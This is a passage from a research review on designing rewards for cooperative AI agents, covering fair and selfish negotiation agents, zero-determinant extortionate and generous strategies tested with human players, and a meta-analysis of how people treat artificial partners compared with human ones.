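| Fair | Fair agent | 5.87 | 6.04 | 11.91 | 6% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.59 | 5.80 | 11.39 | 5% |
| Selfish | Imitator | 4.70 | 5.58 | 10.28 | 20% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 4.59 | 5.20 | 9.79 | 24% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 6.18 | 5.90 | 12.09 | 10% |

The standard selfish agent earned 6.96 points on average when it reached a deal, compared with 6.32 for the fair agent trained with the same imitator. But it failed to reach a deal in about a fifth of its negotiations, which lowered its overall average to 5.58. The fair agent rarely failed and averaged 5.99 overall. Differences in the agents' own points were not statistically significant, so selfishness brought the agents no clear benefit. People earned less with selfish agents, averaging 5.16 points compared with 5.73 with fair ones (p = 0.03).

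The selfish agent that practised with another selfish agent is an exception. People earned more with it than with any other agent, although its reward had no prosocial term. Its practice partner did not give way, so it learned to make concessions to avoid ending up with nothing. As in Overcooked, a better choice of training partner produced some of the benefit that a designer might expect from a social reward.

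The fairness formula may have led the fair agents to worse deals. A fair agent values a deal worth 6 points to each side at 6. It values a deal worth 7 to itself and 10 to its partner at only 7 − 0.75 × 3 = 4.75, so it would choose the first deal even though the second is better for both sides. A selfish agent would choose the second. When they reached a deal, people and the selfish agent that had practised with a selfish partner earned 13.39 points in total, compared with 12.01 to 12.67 for people and the fair agents. A generosity term would not cause this problem, because a partner's gain always raises the agent's reward.

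People were more satisfied with the fair agents than with the selfish agent, even though they earned fewer points with the fair ones. They rated their satisfaction between 4.23 and 4.33 out of 5 with the fair agents and 3.96 with the selfish one.

Fair agents were also vulnerable to selfish ones. When the standard selfish agent negotiated with the fair agent that had practised with the imitator, the selfish agent earned 8.67 points and the fair agent earned 4.72. Two copies of the selfish agent averaged about 1 point each, because they usually failed to agree.

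### Strategies that control the split

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered zero-determinant strategies, which are fixed rules for playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A player using one can force a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does, and can choose whether that relation is generous or exploitative. These strategies don't learn and have no training reward, but experiments with them show how people respond to a partner that combines control with more or less generosity.

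Let x be the strategist's average payoff and y its partner's. As before, R is the payoff for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection. The two kinds of strategy enforce

$$\text{extortionate: } x - P = \chi\,(y - P), \qquad \text{generous: } R - x = \chi\,(R - y),$$

where χ is greater than 1. If χ is 3, an extortioner gains three points above mutual defection for every point its partner gains. A generous strategist instead loses three points below mutual cooperation for every point its partner loses. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* extends extortion to larger groups, where the player's surplus is a fixed multiple of everyone else's combined.

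A strategist enforces the relation by choosing how likely it is to cooperate after each possible outcome. The table shows the strong extortionate strategy tested with people in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014). Payoffs are in units of 10 cents, with the strategist's listed first.

| Last round (strategist, partner) | Payoffs | Chance that the strategist cooperates next | Change from its last move | (x − 1) − 3(y − 1) |
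|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, cooperated | 3, 3 | 0.692 | −0.308 | −4 |
| Cooperated, defected | 0, 5 | 0 | −1 | −13 |
| Defected, cooperated | 5, 0 | 0.538 | +0.538 | 7 |
| Defected, defected | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth column counts cooperating as 1 and defecting as 0. If the strategist has just cooperated and will cooperate again with probability 0.692, the change is 0.692 − 1 = −0.308. In a long game these changes must average zero, because the strategist's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever. In every row, the last column is 13 times the change, apart from rounding, so it must average zero too. This gives x − 1 = 3(y − 1), the extortionate formula with χ = 3.

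The strong generous strategy always cooperates after its partner cooperates. After its partner defects, it cooperates with probability 0.182 if it cooperated in that round and 0.364 if it also defected. The same argument gives 3 − x = 3(3 − y).

The partner can't change the relation, but it can move both payoffs along the line:

| Partner's behaviour | Against the extortioner: strategist, partner | Against the generous strategist: strategist, partner |
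|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.69, 2.23 |
| Always cooperates | 3.73, 1.91 | 3.00, 3.00 |

Switching from constant defection to constant cooperation earns the partner an extra 0.91 points a round against the extortioner and 0.77 against the generous strategist. If people understood the game and cared only about their own money, they would cooperate fully with both, and the extortioner would earn more than the generous strategist.

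### Why two experiments disagreed

In Hilbe and colleagues' experiment, 60 students in Germany each played 60 rounds against a computer program. The program used an extortionate or a generous strategy, either strong (χ = 3) or mild (χ = 1.5). The students weren't told that their opponent was a computer or how many rounds they would play.

The extortioners earned more than the people they played, but less than the generous programs. The strong extortioner averaged 19.2 cents a round and the strong generous program averaged 23.7. People cooperated in 34 per cent of rounds with extortioners and 68 per cent with generous programs. Based on their total pay, people earned about 13 cents a round against the strong extortioner and 28 against the strong generous program.

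Refusing to cooperate with an extortionate program cost people money, but it cost the program more. When someone cooperated 10 per cent less often with the strong extortioner, they lost about 1.1 cents a round and the program lost 2.9. Hilbe and colleagues interpret these refusals as punishment by people who wanted a fair outcome, and more than half of the participants said that equality had affected their decisions.

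Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, reached a different conclusion with 256 students. They used the two strong strategies but varied the number of rounds and whether students knew they were playing a computer. Each combination of strategy and condition had 32 students.

| | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| People did not know it was a computer | Generous program earned more | Generous program earned more |
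| People knew it was a computer | No significant difference | Extortionate program earned more |

The extortioner outscored the generous program only when people both knew they were playing a computer and played 500 rounds. Under those conditions it averaged 2.94 points a round, compared with 2.26 for the generous program. People cooperated with the two programs at similar rates (68 and 65 per cent). In the last 60 rounds the extortioner averaged 3.13 points, more than it could have earned from mutual cooperation.

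The two experiments are compatible, since Wang and colleagues got the earlier result under the earlier conditions. To explain the difference, they suggest that 60 rounds are too few for people to work out a partly random strategy, and that people demand less fairness from a machine than from a person. Another possible reason is that punishment might change a person's behaviour but not a fixed program's. The researchers leave open whether knowing that a strategy is fixed makes a difference.

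In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) analysed data from a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma experiment and found that selfish learning could not fully explain people's behaviour when earning more conflicted with fairness. This is more evidence that slow learning was not the only reason people resisted.

In the 500-round games, people cooperated at similar rates with both programs but earned much less with the extortioner. By the two formulas, people who knew about the computer averaged about 1.65 points a round with the extortioner and 2.75 with the generous program. The extortioner earned 0.68 points a round more than the generous program, but its partners earned 1.11 less. Measuring only cooperation, or only the program's payoff, would have missed the partners' loss.

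### Learning to be fair, and being rewarded for winning

McAvoy and colleagues also simulated a learner with two prosocial aims. It mostly tries to raise the players' total payoff when they earn about the same, and gives more weight to closing the gap when one gets ahead. In a game where a player who cooperates gives up 1 point and its partner gains 2, two selfish learners ended up cooperating in about 6 per cent of runs. When one of the two was the fairer learner instead, most pairs cooperated.

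The fairer learner influences its partner without being rewarded for it. It starts to cooperate under certain conditions, which makes cooperation profitable for the selfish learner, and both then cooperate more. This is close to what a designer would want from a mixed reward, but the simulations involved no people.

*Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) reports experiments in which people played one another. Players did try to extort each other, but they succeeded only when extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Otherwise, cooperation broke down.

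In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, players who behaved like extortioners earned less from the game itself than generous players. Extortion paid off only because of a separate €10 bonus for being competitive. A training reward with a negative b would work like that bonus, because the agent would gain by being ahead even if that meant earning fewer points.

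### Are people less generous to agents?

People may not return an agent's generosity as they would a person's, since they may treat a machine differently. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 146 studies that compared how people treat artificial and human partners of equal ability. The effect sizes below are differences measured in standard deviations, and a negative number means a lower score with agents.

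| Response | Effect | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Moral engagement | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
| Strategic behaviour in economic games | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 | 13 |
| Trust, measured by behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |

The first effect is fairly large. If the scores are normally distributed, the average person dealing with an agent behaves less prosocially than about 74 per cent of people dealing with a human. For example, people shared less with agents in Dictator games. Moral engagement includes moral acts, moral intentions and feelings of guilt.

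However, people's strategic choices hardly differed. A person who shares in a Dictator game gains nothing from it because the other player can't respond, but in a repeated game a person can earn more by cooperating with an agent that returns cooperation. This pattern suggests that agents should make cooperation worthwhile instead of relying on people's kindness, and so favours conditional generosity over a fixed generosity weight.

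The meta-analysis found a small effect on strategic behaviour, while people in Wang and colleagues' experiment treated an extortioner differently when they knew it was a computer. Both results could be right, because the meta-analysis averages over many games and partners and could easily hide a large effect with one type of partner. The meta-analysis is a preprint, and the studies it combines date from 2003 to 2024. Some of them used agents that a person secretly controlled, so people may respond differently to current systems.

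### Testing the full mixture with people

None of these experiments tested people with an agent trained on the full mixed reward. The generous Coins agents had no influence term or inequality penalty, and Chawla and colleagues' fair negotiators had inequality penalties but no influence or generosity term. Zero-determinant strategies combine control with generosity, but a designer sets both in advance. The literature search mentioned earlier found no agent trained on the full mixture, so researchers would probably have to train one before testing it with people.

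Coins would be a practical place to start. Researchers could train four agents, one with an influence term, one with a generosity term, one with both and one with neither, and let people choose whether to keep playing with them. They should show people their scores, so that people don't prefer a warm agent just because they guess it earns them more. They should also record what both sides earn and tell only half the participants that their partner is a computer. Some games should run for hundreds of rounds, because people who resist an agent that steers them to its own advantage in a short game might eventually give in.
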